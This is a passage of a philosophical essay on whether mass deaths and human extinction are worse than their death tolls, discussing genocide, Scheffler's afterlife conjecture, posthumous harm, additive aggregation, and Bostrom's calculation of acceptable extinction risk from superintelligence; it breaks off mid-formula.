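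The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust did not cut Jews off from their heritage the way slavery cut Africans off from theirs, because the central traditions of Judaism endured. Card replies that a tradition can survive while particular people lose their connection to it. Some hidden children grew up as Christians and learned only later, if ever, that they were Jewish. Other survivors remembered the life of their village well but had nobody left to live it with. She seems right, since a person who knows how to hold a family festival still can't hold one alone.

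*Social death and the loss of a 'world'* (2017) applies the idea to Sudan. It draws on interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains, and finds that social death captures the depth of their suffering. But they had all moved to Britain or the United States, so some of their loss may have come from exile. Interviews also cannot show whether the dead lost anything beyond their lives.

It is hardest to show that the dead lost their community in the villages on the Eastern Front where mobile killing units murdered everyone without warning, because the villagers had their community until the last few hours. Card answers that they suffered a sudden social death, because the killers took away their control over their most important interests and their chance to mourn. If this means only the terror of those hours, it adds little to an ordinary account of suffering. But Card also thinks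 some interests outlast the person who has them. If they do, a grandmother who wanted her grandchildren to speak her language loses something more when they die with her.

Card claims only that this harm is ethically distinct. She says she merely wants to question the assumption that it is no worse than the harm of other mass killings. Her argument therefore gives a reason to look beyond the death toll of a genocide, but no way to determine how many additional deaths would be equally bad.

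### When courage stops making sense

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear describes how the Crow of the western United States, whose last great chief was Plenty Coups, lost the meaning of their acts. Charles Taylor wrote in his review for The New York Review of Books that the issue is not genocide, because many Crow survived, although their culture was gone.

Crow warriors won honour by counting coups, and the most honourable coup was to strike an armed enemy with a stick before harming him. Public Discourse (2023) describes how a warrior would hold his ground beside his coup-stick or die trying, and quotes Lear's remark that the enemy had to recognise that he was about to be destroyed. If a warrior died beside his stick, every Crow could understand his death, and his killer probably could too.

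In 1884 the United States government confined the Crow to a reservation, where it outlawed tribal warfare. According to a discussion of Lear's book in The Point, stealing a neighbouring tribe's horses, once a coup, became a matter for the police. However brave a young man was, he could no longer count a coup. Plenty Coups said that after the buffalo went away, "after this nothing happened", although he went on to marry, move to the reservation and testify before Congress. According to The Christian Century's *What does it mean to hope?*, Lear takes him to mean not only that the Crow were dejected, but that they no longer had a story of that period to tell in the first person.

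Disease and war had killed many Crow during the nineteenth century, so their loss did involve death. But further deaths did not cause it. Even if those people had lived, counting coup would have stopped making sense once the buffalo and the fighting were gone.

In Lear's example, nothing that happened in 1884 could change what the deaths of earlier warriors had meant. When a man died beside his stick in 1850, his people understood what he had done. His descendants lost the chance to die such a death themselves, and perhaps in time the ability to understand his. But they could still make new customs, and Plenty Coups helped put the Crow in a position to do so. No such recovery is possible after the Last Day. The Point raises the worry that AI could make ideas such as merit equally hard to understand, which it could do without killing anyone.

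### An earthquake and a genocide with the same toll

Suppose an earthquake kills 100,000 people scattered across a large country, all within a minute. Suppose also that a government, over three years, murders 100,000 of the 110,000 members of a people who live in one valley and have their own language. Most people would probably think that the genocide takes more meaning from its victims' deaths than the earthquake does. If deaths lost their meaning because they were simultaneous, the earthquake should take more.

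The two events also differ in whether there are killers and in what happens to a community, so we need two more cases. In one, the earthquake strikes the valley and kills the same 100,000 people. In the other, the government picks 100,000 people by lot from the whole country and murders them.

| Case | Period | Killers | The victims' community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered earthquake | one minute | no | survives |
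| Valley earthquake | one minute | no | ends |
| Murder by lot | three years | yes | survives |
| Valley genocide | three years | yes | ends |

The two earthquakes kill the same number of people in the same time. After the scattered one, neighbours bury the dead and teach the orphans the songs their parents knew. After the valley earthquake, the 10,000 survivors find homes among strangers, and their children grow up speaking another language. Much of what Card describes has happened to these survivors, even though no killer was involved.

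The valley earthquake and the valley genocide differ in how the victims die. The earthquake's victims die at home with people who know them. The government's victims may spend three years watching their neighbours disappear, and if the killers hide the bodies and punish anyone who asks, the victims also lose their own deaths in the sense Arendt described. Murder by lot could take this from its victims too, even though their communities survive. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are a real case of murder that left communities standing. They killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning, and Card suggests that they were perhaps mass murder but not genocide.

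Timing still matters indirectly. If the valley lost 100,000 people over a century, births could replace them and parents could pass on the language. The deaths destroy the community only if they come faster than it can renew itself, which would be true whether they took three years or one minute.

Historians face a version of this comparison in the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas and Australia. Card recounts that Steven Katz denies these were genocides, because the victims were killed by disease rather than by murderers, while David Stannard argues that the epidemics were not simply accidents. Their dispute affects whom we should blame, but the last speaker of a language was equally alone whichever of them is right.

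Adorno wrote that the 1755 Lisbon earthquake was enough to cure Voltaire of the belief that God had made the best of all possible worlds, but that it was insignificant beside the hell people had made out of human evil. He may be right about what each event does to our trust in the world. It doesn't follow that a child who died in Lisbon lost less than a child who died in a camp, setting aside what each suffered beforehand.

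### What the killers could not take

The valley genocide may seem worse than the valley earthquake partly because we are judging the killers. Suppose one woman dies in a hotel fire that also burns the guest register, and another dies in a camp that keeps no record of her name. Both families search for years. The guards wronged the second woman terribly, but apart from her suffering before she died, it is hard to name anything she lost that the first woman did not. Arendt could answer that it is bad for a person when everyone with power over her treats her as nothing, even if she doesn't feel it. An earthquake could not inflict this loss, because it would depend on what the killers thought and did. Card's definition of evil requires both a culpable wrong and an intolerable harm, so it allows the difference to lie in either the killers' wrong or the victim's loss.

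Arendt's claim that a prisoner's death only sealed the fact that he "had never really existed" is also too strong. The killers wanted that to be true, but a tailor who died in a camp had still raised four children and made half the coats in his town. The camps could ruin the end of his life without making the rest of it meaningless. Arendt herself admitted that individuality is the hardest part of a person to destroy and the easiest to repair.

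Arendt later gave up the idea that a regime could make people vanish from memory. Robin (2013), in *The History of Fear, Part 4*, writes that she "completely overhauled" her theory of terror in her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the camps. In that book, *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt (1963) discusses Peter Bamm, a German army doctor who knew that the SS were gassing Jews in Sevastopol and did nothing. Bamm explained that anyone who protested would have disappeared in silence, so the sacrifice would have been useless. Arendt answered that "the holes of oblivion do not exist", because there are too many people in the world and someone will always be left to tell the story. Rousset, for instance, had lived to write the book that she quoted. Her own example was Anton Schmidt, a German sergeant who had died for helping Jewish partisans. When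 a witness told his story at the trial, the courtroom fell silent for two minutes.

Testimony can sometimes restore a victim's name and story. At Belsen, according to Time, the signs on the long burial mounds gave only numbers, such as "Here lie 2,500 bodies". Remembrance can also give the dead a false meaning. Partisan Review (2003) describes how Christians came to remember murdered Jews as holy martyrs, encouraged by the word "holocaust", which means a burnt offering. A baby killed in a gas chamber was not a martyr, because a martyr accepts death for a faith. Adorno thought it unjust to the victims to squeeze any meaning out of their fate. Recorded interviews also cannot bring back the communities that were destroyed, such as towns where people spoke Yiddish in the street.

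Arendt's answer to Bamm depends on people being left to hear the story. Some were left after every genocide in history, because the killers never controlled the whole world, but no one would be left after the Last Day.

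## How far the value of a life depends on others living on

If a catastrophe will leave no survivors, the living may lose something before it comes, because much of what they do assumes that other people will outlive them. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler examined this assumption in a pair of lectures, *The Afterlife* (2012), which became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). Scheffler, who does not believe in life after death, uses "collective afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He thinks it matters to us far more than we notice.

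### Doomsday and infertility

Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks most people would feel dismay, although they would never experience the destruction, and would lose interest in many of the things they now do. He thinks few would judge it by weighing the joy that would end against the cruelty that would end too.

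His main example is a scientist looking for a cure for cancer. The cure may be decades away, and its value lies mostly in the number of people it would help over a long period, so the asteroid makes her work much less worth doing. The same goes for designing safer buildings, reforming an institution or keeping up a tradition. People might also stop having children, who could outlive them by a month at most. Scientists work cheerfully on cancer today even though many of them expect to die before anyone finds a cure, so the research seems worth doing without their own survival, but only if other people live on.

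The asteroid also kills the people we love before their time, and that alone could explain our horror. To remove this factor, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for twenty-five years. As in the Childless Ending, nobody has to die early, so if this future is dreadful, the death toll cannot be the reason. James imagines widespread apathy, with people losing interest even in sex and the government opening pornography shops to revive it.

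Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them. He is tentative about the details and unsure whether the conjecture applies to pleasures such as music and good food. He thinks relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would probably still matter a great deal.

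This is a guess about psychology, which surveys can test. Scheffler considers two less interesting explanations for the despair. The first is that the last generation would fear for their old age, with nobody younger to nurse them or grow their food. He replies that people would still see a catastrophe even if robots could look after everyone, which seems right. The second is that people would despair only because they had grown up expecting others to live after them and then learned that nobody would. Scheffler finds it implausible that people who had always known they were the last generation would feel much better. He has less support for this claim, since people adapt to much that sounds unbearable in advance. The Childless Ending raises a similar doubt, because people who have chosen to be the last generation may have accepted it.

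### Whether strangers matter more to us than we do

Nearly everyone now alive will be dead in a century, yet governments don't treat this as an emergency. The infertile world differs only in that nobody new will be born, and everyone there regards this as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that in one respect the strangers who would come after us matter more to us than our own survival, or even the survival of the people we love. We find our lives worthwhile even though we know we will die, but we would find this harder if we knew that nobody would come after us.

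Even if the value of our lives depends on others living on, it does not follow that people would do more to save humanity than to save themselves. Scheffler suspects that they sometimes would. He says that if he had to choose between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human on earth, he would not hesitate to choose the earlier death. He admits that this shows little altruism, because he would also rather die along with everyone else than live on alone. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a better test, in which you either die sooner and humanity survives, or live to old age and humanity perishes when you do. Loneliness can't be the reason for choosing the earlier death in this case, because other people are alive until you die either way.

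Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who wrote commentaries for the book, objected when Scheffler described this as a limit to our egoism. As the philosopher Mark Johnston explains their point in a review for Boston Review, if the end of humanity would rob me of my motivation, I have a selfish reason to want humanity to continue, perhaps only for the few generations it takes to keep my spirits up. Scheffler answered that the word "egoism" doesn't matter much, and that the surprising part was that we would still be vulnerable to the fate of people we will never know.

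Johnston's own, more damaging objection is that something can be necessary for everything we care about without being what we care about most. Nothing would matter to us if the Big Bang had not happened, but nobody thinks the Big Bang matters more than their children. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection that used oxygen as the example. He replied that the survival of humanity, unlike oxygen, matters to us in its own right, and that we would take its loss as a reason to value other things less. That distinguishes humanity from oxygen, but it does not show that humanity's survival matters more to us than those other things. A pianist may see no reason to practise if nobody will ever hear her play, and still care far more about her daughter than about any audience.

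Johnston also suspects that we are calm about everyone's mortality because we have learned to love people as mortals, whereas we have never had to think of humanity that way. He objects that Scheffler's comparison is lopsided, because Scheffler describes the infertile world vividly but mentions the deaths of our loved ones only as a consequence of their mortality. For a fairer test, Johnston imagines that everyone he cares about belongs to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity. If the tribe died now, humanity would last a few generations longer. Johnston does not know what he would choose, and doubts that such imaginary cases can settle whether we are more attached to our loved ones or to humanity's survival.

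In her commentary, Seana Shiffrin asked whether we want the things we value to survive, or only want there to be people who value things. Scheffler suggests in his lectures that most of us hope later generations will share our values, but also want humanity to survive even though those values will change in ways we would not welcome.

### Whether people would be right to despair

Suppose astronomers wrongly announce that an asteroid will destroy the earth in fifty years, and discover their mistake only after most of today's researchers have retired. Many researchers lose heart, which is reasonable given the evidence, but any work they do in those years is worth as much as it would have been without the announcement. Now suppose the asteroid is real and nobody sees it coming. Researchers work happily to the end, but if the value of their work depends on the future, much of it is worth less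 than they think. So people losing motivation, even reasonably, and their lives being worth less might each happen without the other.

Scheffler draws similar distinctions, and admits that his conjecture directly supports only the claim about motivation. He gives the other claims some support by imagining a drug that would make people in the infertile world believe, falsely, that humanity would go on. They would regain their enthusiasm, but we would not think this as good as restoring the future. So we seem to believe that the value of our activities depends on whether people really will live on. Scheffler concedes that this belief could be mistaken. He thinks a mistake is unlikely about cancer research, but is less certain about a historian's work on the Bulgarian army.

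Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, thinks that despair at humanity's coming end would often be unreasonable. He imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition when she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will admire it, and it will melt by dawn, as she always knew, so it is hard to see why it should now be worth less. Scheffler could reply that she was also carrying on the tradition of sculpture, which will soon end, but that seems a small part of why anyone would make a sculpture for one night. Timmerman also allows, citing Frankfurt, that even cancer research may keep some value simply because it is so difficult.

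People whose work does lose its value could find other work. Timmerman describes a young cancer researcher who reasonably expects her life to have a total value of *n*. When she learns that humanity is ending, her research is worth less than she thought, and the expected total falls below *n*. If she can bring it back to *n* or more by doing something else, the ending has not been bad for her on the whole. He thinks most people would have plenty of ways to do this. Most jobs already serve people who are alive now. More than a billion people live in extreme poverty, and he argues that someone with a moderate disposable income could save hundreds of lives by giving to the right charities. People could also use up oil and water without worrying about their grandchildren. Wolf thought they might find a new solidarity in knowing that they were all in the same position. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s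 “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, likewise argues that value and meaning might survive both of Scheffler's scenarios.

This is a good answer to the claim that the ending would ruin people's lives, but it does not show that they would lose nothing. The charities already existed, so if the researcher could have had an equally good life by leaving the laboratory earlier, the ending has only pushed her into a choice she could already have made, and it has removed one of the good lives open to her. The work of saving children would also run out quickly, since five years after the last birth there would be no children under five. Changing one's life also takes time, and Timmerman accepts that people who learn of the end just before they die cannot make up for what they lose.

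Timmerman thinks two regrets would be appropriate even if nobody's life turns out worse overall. Would-be parents who turned down jobs and moved house for the sake of children could regret having made those sacrifices for nothing. It would also be reasonable to regret that the world will contain so much less good than we expected, which Timmerman compares to learning that a black hole will swallow a distant planet just before intelligent life appears on it.

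### The last generation and the ones before it

Johnston asks us to suppose that people can live valuable lives only if some people after them also do. Nobody comes after the last generation, so their lives would not be valuable. The generation before them would then have no valuable lives after it, so its lives would not be valuable either, and so on back to the first human beings. Since humanity will certainly end some day, the supposition implies that no human life has ever had value. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays each investor with money from later ones.

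One way to stop the regress is to require only that somebody lives after us, whatever their lives are like. Then only the last generation fails to meet the requirement. But Johnston doubts that anyone can comfortably accept this weaker requirement and reject the stronger one. He would find it just as demoralising if our descendants did nothing but appear on reality television as if we had no descendants.

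A better way out is to suppose that only part of a life's value depends on the future. Johnston himself points to joys like eating, conversation and music, which need nothing to come after them. To see how this works, suppose that each generation's lives are worth 6 units in themselves, and that they gain a further 0.4 units for every unit of value in the next generation's lives:

value of a generation's lives = 6 + 0.4 × value of the next generation's lives

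The last generation's lives are worth 6. Their parents' lives are worth 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, their grandparents' 9.36, and the values for earlier generations approach 10. The end of humanity therefore lowers the value of the last generation's lives by 4 units, their parents' by 1.6 and their great-grandparents' by about a quarter of a unit. If lives had no value in themselves, so that the 6 became 0, every generation's lives would be worth 0, which is Johnston's regress.

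These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits something that puzzled Scheffler. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh at him, though in the infertile world his reaction might make sense. Scheffler's explanation is that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters. If the dependence weakens with each generation, another explanation is that Alvy loses almost nothing because the end is so far away.

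### An end that nobody sees coming

If the prospect of extinction harms the living only by destroying their motivation, a Last Day without warning takes nothing from them beyond their lives. Universal infertility, however, might harm them a great deal. Suppose it lowered the value of everyone's remaining forty years by a fifth. Each person would lose the equivalent of eight good years, and the present population would lose about 66 billion years, a fifth of what they would lose by dying on the Last Day. So the claim about motivation implies that slow, public endings do extra harm, but it gives no reason to think that a sudden one is worse than its death toll. It even gives some reason to prefer a sudden catastrophe to the same one announced ten years ahead, although a warning might also help people to prevent it, or at least to say goodbye.

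Any further harm on an unforeseen Last Day must come from the claim about value, and it is easy to count that harm twice. A 45-year-old cancer researcher who dies on the Last Day loses about forty years of life and the chance to help find a cure. The deprivation account already includes both losses. The remaining question is whether it is also bad for her that nobody else can find the cure.

Comparing two other hypothetical researchers isolates this. Both are 45 and halfway through the same promising work on a cancer drug when they die instantly in car crashes. One dies a century before humanity ends. Her colleagues finish the drug in twenty years, and it saves 100,000 people a year for the next eighty years, or 8 million people. The other dies the day before an unforeseen Last Day, and nothing comes of her work.

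The Last Day shortens neither researcher's life, since both are already dead. Without the crashes, the early researcher would have lived another forty years, while the late one would have died the next day. Until the crashes, their lives were equally long and contained the same pleasures and hopes. If it is still worse to have been the late researcher, then something that happens after a person's death can be bad for her.

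### Harm after death

Thomas Nagel gave early support to this idea in his 1970 essay "Death". He argued that it is bad for a man if his friends betray and despise him behind his back, even if he never finds out. Finding out would hurt because the betrayal is already a misfortune. If people can suffer misfortunes they never experience, it is not obvious that those misfortunes have to happen while they are alive.

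In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg imagined a woman who spends thirty years building up an institution, which collapses a month before she dies. Her friends hide the news from her, and she dies contented. Anyone who thinks the collapse was bad for her has to explain why it would have been harmless just after her death, since she would have known nothing about it in either case.

One objection is that by then there is nobody left to harm. George Pitcher answered it in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), and Feinberg adopted his answer. The victim is the woman as she was when she was alive, and what was bad for her is that her hopes were going to fail. Later events make this true of her without changing her, though she had no way of knowing it. Pitcher's example fits the Last Day. If the world blows up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, Reagan is already the second-to-last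 president while he is still in office.

On this account, the late researcher spent her career on work that was going to come to nothing. That made her life worse if it is good for us when our desires are fulfilled, but this view needs a limit, because people want many things that have little to do with their own lives. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who is ill, hoping that she will recover, and never hearing of her again. Her recovery would hardly benefit him. The same may be true of a general wish that humanity flourish. The case that the researcher's life went worse is stronger, because she gave twenty years to the drug, and whether she helped to cure anybody is a fact about her own life.

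However, her work would have been equally fruitless if a fire had destroyed her notes, so her loss does not depend on the world ending. The Last Day does the same to everyone who relied on others to finish their work, and leaves nobody to start again. The early researcher has much less to regret, because the drug had already helped people for eighty years when humanity ended, and a better treatment would probably have replaced it before long. Many of the hopes that people place in posterity, including Morgenthau's hope of being remembered by family, require humanity to survive them by only decades.

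Later events might also make a life's work worse than fruitless. In *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life and What Happens After We Die*, Nyholm uses "anti-meaning" for the opposite of meaning, not just its absence, and connects it with the deaths or suffering of people who live after us. Suppose a virologist publishes a method, and a year after her death someone uses it to cause the Last Day. Her life's work seems to have gone worse than that of a colleague whose results nobody used.

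Demographers estimate that roughly 110 billion people have lived and died, and the end of humanity might be a loss to them too. If the Last Day deprived each of them of the equivalent of one day of good life, the total would be about 300 million years, less than a thousandth of the 330 billion years that people now alive would lose. The two losses would be equal only if each of the dead lost the equivalent of three years, which is hard to believe because most of them left no project that anyone is still trying to finish.

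### What the living owe to past people

Even if the dead cannot become worse off, the living may owe them something. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that causing extinction would wrong the people who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Their argument rests on the idea that when someone makes a sacrifice for your good, they trust you to make the most of it. They consider a case in which humanity unanimously decides to end itself, so that nobody alive has a complaint. The Childless Ending could be such a case.

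That idea is plausible on a small scale. If a friend gives you a kidney and you ruin it within a year by drinking, she can fairly complain. But she has no complaint if you look after the kidney for forty years and decide not to have children, even though only her gift made it possible for you to have them. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that "realising the benefits of a sacrifice" is ambiguous, and that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from coming into existence.

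The ambiguity matters for the sacrifices people usually have in mind. A soldier who died in 1944 to liberate a French town has already given several generations their freedom. If the townspeople's descendants peacefully stopped having children in 2100, it would be odd to say that they had wasted his death. It would be less odd to say so if they blew up the town. Either way, the argument is about wrongdoing, so it gives no reason to think that extinction by an asteroid would be a worse outcome.

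Knutzen is also sceptical about debts to past people, but thinks that unfinished projects matter anyway. He contrasts his view with Scheffler's emphasis on preserving what we value, which a culture that never changed could do. Knutzen cares about projects with a goal. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so scientists can come closer to completing it, whereas art has no such goal and artists can only continue it. He compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the early runners share the victory even though they died long before it. On this view, the early cancer researcher shares in her successors' eventual success, while the late one, who did her part just as well, does not because nobody was left to continue her work.

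Knutzen accepts that this reason to regret extinction would therefore disappear if humanity completed its projects. He also quotes Wolf's remark that once a life is meaningful enough, there may be no self-interested reason to make it more meaningful. The same could be true of humanity. A species that has discovered evolution, relativity and the structure of DNA may already have a meaningful enough history, even if it never finds a unified theory of physics. Masny (2025) argues in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if the analogy between individual and collective meaning holds, our meaning-based reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from the ones Knutzen gives.

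Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, doubts that our contributions are what matters. He agrees with Scheffler that we can reasonably care more about humanity's future than about ourselves, but he thinks the reason is our attachment to humanity. That reason would apply to a retired bus driver who has no unfinished projects and no pupils. Her attachment falls somewhere between a mother's love for her daughter and Parfit's passing hope for a stranger. If she dies the night before an unforeseen Last Day, how much she loses depends on which of the two her attachment more closely resembles.

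## The view that only the victims' losses count

If the bus driver loses something when humanity ends, the loss is hers. Someone could count it, along with the years that everyone loses on the Last Day, and then stop counting. On this additive view, we work out how bad a mass death is one person at a time:

badness of a mass death = the victims' losses, added up + the harm to survivors

The additive view differs from comparing death tolls because some victims lose more than others. Extinction is still very bad on this view, although philosophers who apply it there, and call it the equivalence view, see nothing bad in the empty world that follows. The people of the Last Day lose some 330 billion years of life and the Sudden Million lose about 40 million, so on the additive view the Last Day is roughly 8,200 times as bad, and no worse than that.

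### Adding up separate losses

Hilda loses the same 20 units of good life whether she dies alone or at the same moment as a million strangers. If her daughter dies too, the additive view can count the failure of Hilda's hopes for her daughter as a further loss to Hilda. The view leaves out only what is bad for nobody, so anyone who thinks that dying together makes things worse has to say who is worse off, or explain how something can be bad without being bad for anyone.

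Nobody experiences the sum of the victims' losses, either. C. S. Lewis pointed out in *The Problem of Pain* (1940) that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody in the room has a toothache twice as bad. Similarly, if a million people each lose 40 years of life, nobody loses 40 million years. But this argument may also undermine the additive view. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek used similar reasoning to deny that numbers count at all, and thought that someone who could save either one stranger or five might as well toss a coin. To avoid his conclusion, defenders of the additive view have to hold that each additional victim gives us another equally strong reason to act, even though nobody suffers the sum.

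Treating deaths as worse when people die together also has an odd consequence for rescuers. Suppose we score an event in which *n* people die together as *n* to the power 1.1, instead of as *n*. One death then scores 1, and a million deaths score about 4 million. Rescuing one person from the Sudden Million lowers the score by about 4.4, while rescuing four people from four unrelated accidents lowers it by 4. By this score, a rescuer who can't do both should save the one and let the four die. The families of the four could fairly complain that the rescuer passed them over only because too few other people were dying with them.

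The extra badness could belong to the event as a whole, for instance to the destruction of a people, so that no single victim counts for more. Card's account of genocide could support this view. But a defender of the additive view will count whatever the destruction of a people takes from its members, living and dead, as part of those members' losses. Only some badness beyond those losses would be a reason to give up the additive view.

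The additive view can also explain part of the feeling that sudden disasters are worse. Suppose a million people would each have lived forty more years. If a sudden disaster kills them all now, each loses forty years. If the same people instead die gradually, five years later on average, they lose an average of 35 years each. The sudden disaster is worse by 5 million years of life because it kills people sooner. The difference disappears if the victims die at the same ages in both cases.

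### Mourners and ruined hospitals

Survivors can suffer a great deal, and their total suffering depends on how many of them there are. Suppose everyone has five close relations, and losing one of them harms a survivor as much as losing half a good year. If the Sudden Million are scattered across the world, nearly all their relations survive, so for each death the victim loses 40 years and the mourners together lose the equivalent of another 2.5. On the Last Day, no relations survive to mourn, so the loss from each death is only the victim's 40 years.

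As a disaster grows, there are more people to mourn but fewer people to mourn them. If a fraction *f* of humanity dies at random, each victim leaves 5 × (1 − *f*) mourners on average, so

number of bereavements = 5 × population × *f* × (1 − *f*)

The number of bereavements among survivors is highest when half of humanity dies, at about 10 billion. A disaster that kills 1 percent of people and one that kills 99 percent both cause about 400 million. Most people have lost nobody close to them after the smaller disaster, whereas the 82 million survivors of the larger one have each lost almost everyone they love. Grief might not add up in this way, though. Another death might not make a man who has already lost his wife and four children feel any worse, or it might be more than he can bear.

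The collapse of hospitals, farms and power stations, by contrast, tends to get worse as the death toll rises, until nobody is left to need them. Suppose half of humanity dies and each of the 4.1 billion survivors loses the equivalent of ten good years to the collapse. The dead lose 164 billion years and the survivors 41 billion, for a total of 50 years lost per death. Survivors can also benefit, as English labourers did when their wages rose after the Black Death, and anyone who holds the additive view has to count these gains too.

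So a partial disaster can be far worse than the losses of the dead, because it also harms survivors, while a total one leaves no survivors to harm. However, it would be a mistake to count the grief of the Ordinary Century again by treating its absence as a further point in the Last Day's favor. The value of Hilda's remaining years depends on all the good and bad they would have contained, including her grief when her parents died, so measuring her loss by that value already subtracts the grief.

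### What a court would award for the end of the world

Some people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator beneath the border of France and Switzerland, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. No court ruled on the merits. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) asked how a judge could decide such a lawsuit. American judges sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which someone should take a precaution if its burden is less than the possible loss multiplied by the probability of that loss. If the end of the world is an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite even at a risk of one in a trillion but zero at a risk of exactly zero, and physicists who call the risk insignificant could mean either.

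Putting a finite price on extinction did not help much. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by 6 billion people, and doubled the result to allow for future lives. On his figures, an earlier accelerator on Long Island would do $100 million more harm than good. Johnson lowered the value of a life to $35,000 and raised Posner's guess about the benefits of the research, and the same accelerator came out $1.1 billion ahead. (He seems to have left out Posner's doubling, but with it the gain would still be about $950 million.)

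Posner had chosen a low figure for the value of a life because people demand little or no money to accept a minuscule risk. Workers in dangerous jobs, who face larger risks, value their lives at about $5 million. Johnson objected that someone who dies in an unlikely accident is just as dead as someone who dies in a likely one. On the additive view, Johnson is right, because a victim's loss does not depend on how probable it was.

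Johnson then tried an argument from tort law, the law that makes people pay for harm they do. In the United States, relatives can claim for what they lose by a death, and the victim's estate can claim for pain before it. Neither can claim for the death itself, so someone who negligently and instantly kills a person with no family will usually owe nothing. By this reasoning, if a black hole swallowed the earth, the loss might be zero, because there would be "no soul left to shed a tear". When Johnson instead priced five billion years of future human life, he got $3.87 septillion, or nearly 4 followed by 24 zeros. He concluded that cost–benefit analysis is of little help in the case.

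The common objection to any method that puts the loss at zero applies only to methods that leave out the victim. If we count only what the survivors suffer, a man who has killed a father could reduce the loss by killing the widow and children as well. Civil courts have a practical reason to leave the victim out, because they can't compensate a dead person, but criminal courts will still convict someone who murders a hermit. If we count the victims' own losses, the loss from the black hole is 330 billion years of life, even though nobody mourns. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death is nothing to us can't count those losses, and is left with Johnson's zero.

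A milder form of the objection remains, because the additive view still implies that a disaster is slightly less bad if there are no mourners. It can, however, explain why killing the mourners would not improve a disaster. Killing one of them would spare that person at most five griefs, worth 2.5 years, but would take away 40 years of life. That could be an improvement only if the survivors' lives would hardly be worth living.

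### Deaths that were coming anyway

In his 2026 essay *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker goes further than the additive view requires. He calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen." He argues that everyone now alive will die unless somebody develops AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can). He would therefore accept a substantial risk of human extinction rather than stop AI altogether.

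But if it hardly matters that the Last Day brings each death forward by forty years on average, it is hard to see why murder is wrong, since every murder victim was going to die anyway.

Decker answers much as Epicurus did, comparing being dead to being asleep. He gives nonexistence a value of zero rather than a negative one. However, if a good life has positive value, someone who dies forty years early has lost forty good years.

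Decker could deny that this is a loss, but then he would have no reason to want AGI. A woman who lives for 1,400 years instead of eighty will still die, so by his reasoning AGI would also only change when people die. If postponing death is a great benefit, hastening it must be a great harm. One of his readers similarly objected that if only the living count, the timing of their deaths is extremely important.

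His other arguments are stronger. We all put others at some risk of death when we drive to work or go out with the flu, so imposing some risk can't be wrong in principle. Whether a risk is acceptable then depends on its size and on what people would get in return. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death for a chance of immortality.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom worked out how large that risk could be if only the interests of people alive now count. He sticks to what he calls mundane considerations, which exclude theology, aliens and the moral status of digital minds, among other things. He first compares never launching superintelligence with launching it at once, which has a probability *x* of immediately killing everybody.

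Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07 percent a year. A person who faces that risk every year can expect to live for about 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

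Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of success, 1 − *x*, has to be more than about 2.9 percent. So *x* can be as high as 97 percent. At that level of risk, each person has a 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years, or an average of 42 more years.

This is the additive view without survivors' grief. In the model, a 97 percent chance of the Last Day is acceptable, even though it means almost 8 billion expected deaths, because the remaining 3 percent chance offers so many years of life. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the calculation would be the same if *x* were the expected share of people who die rather than the chance that everyone dies.

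The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people would gain. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, launching would be worthwhile only at a risk below one in three. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, the highest acceptable risk would be two in three.

Bostrom treats this model as a starting point. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, even with a $10,000 bonus for winning. This suggests that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. With the middle value he takes from health economics research, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much, and the threshold falls to 93 percent.

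Discounting makes a much larger difference. The 97 percent threshold applies only to people who care equally about every future year. If they care 3 percent less about each successive year, most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing, and under Bostrom's equations, the threshold is about 44 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to about 72 percent.

### How long to wait

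People can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Waiting has a cost, because about 2.5 percent of a population with 40 years left will die each year. It is worth waiting another year if the research lowers the risk by more than ordinary mortality lowers people's chances of living to see a successful launch. Without discounting, Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

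acceptable risk = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

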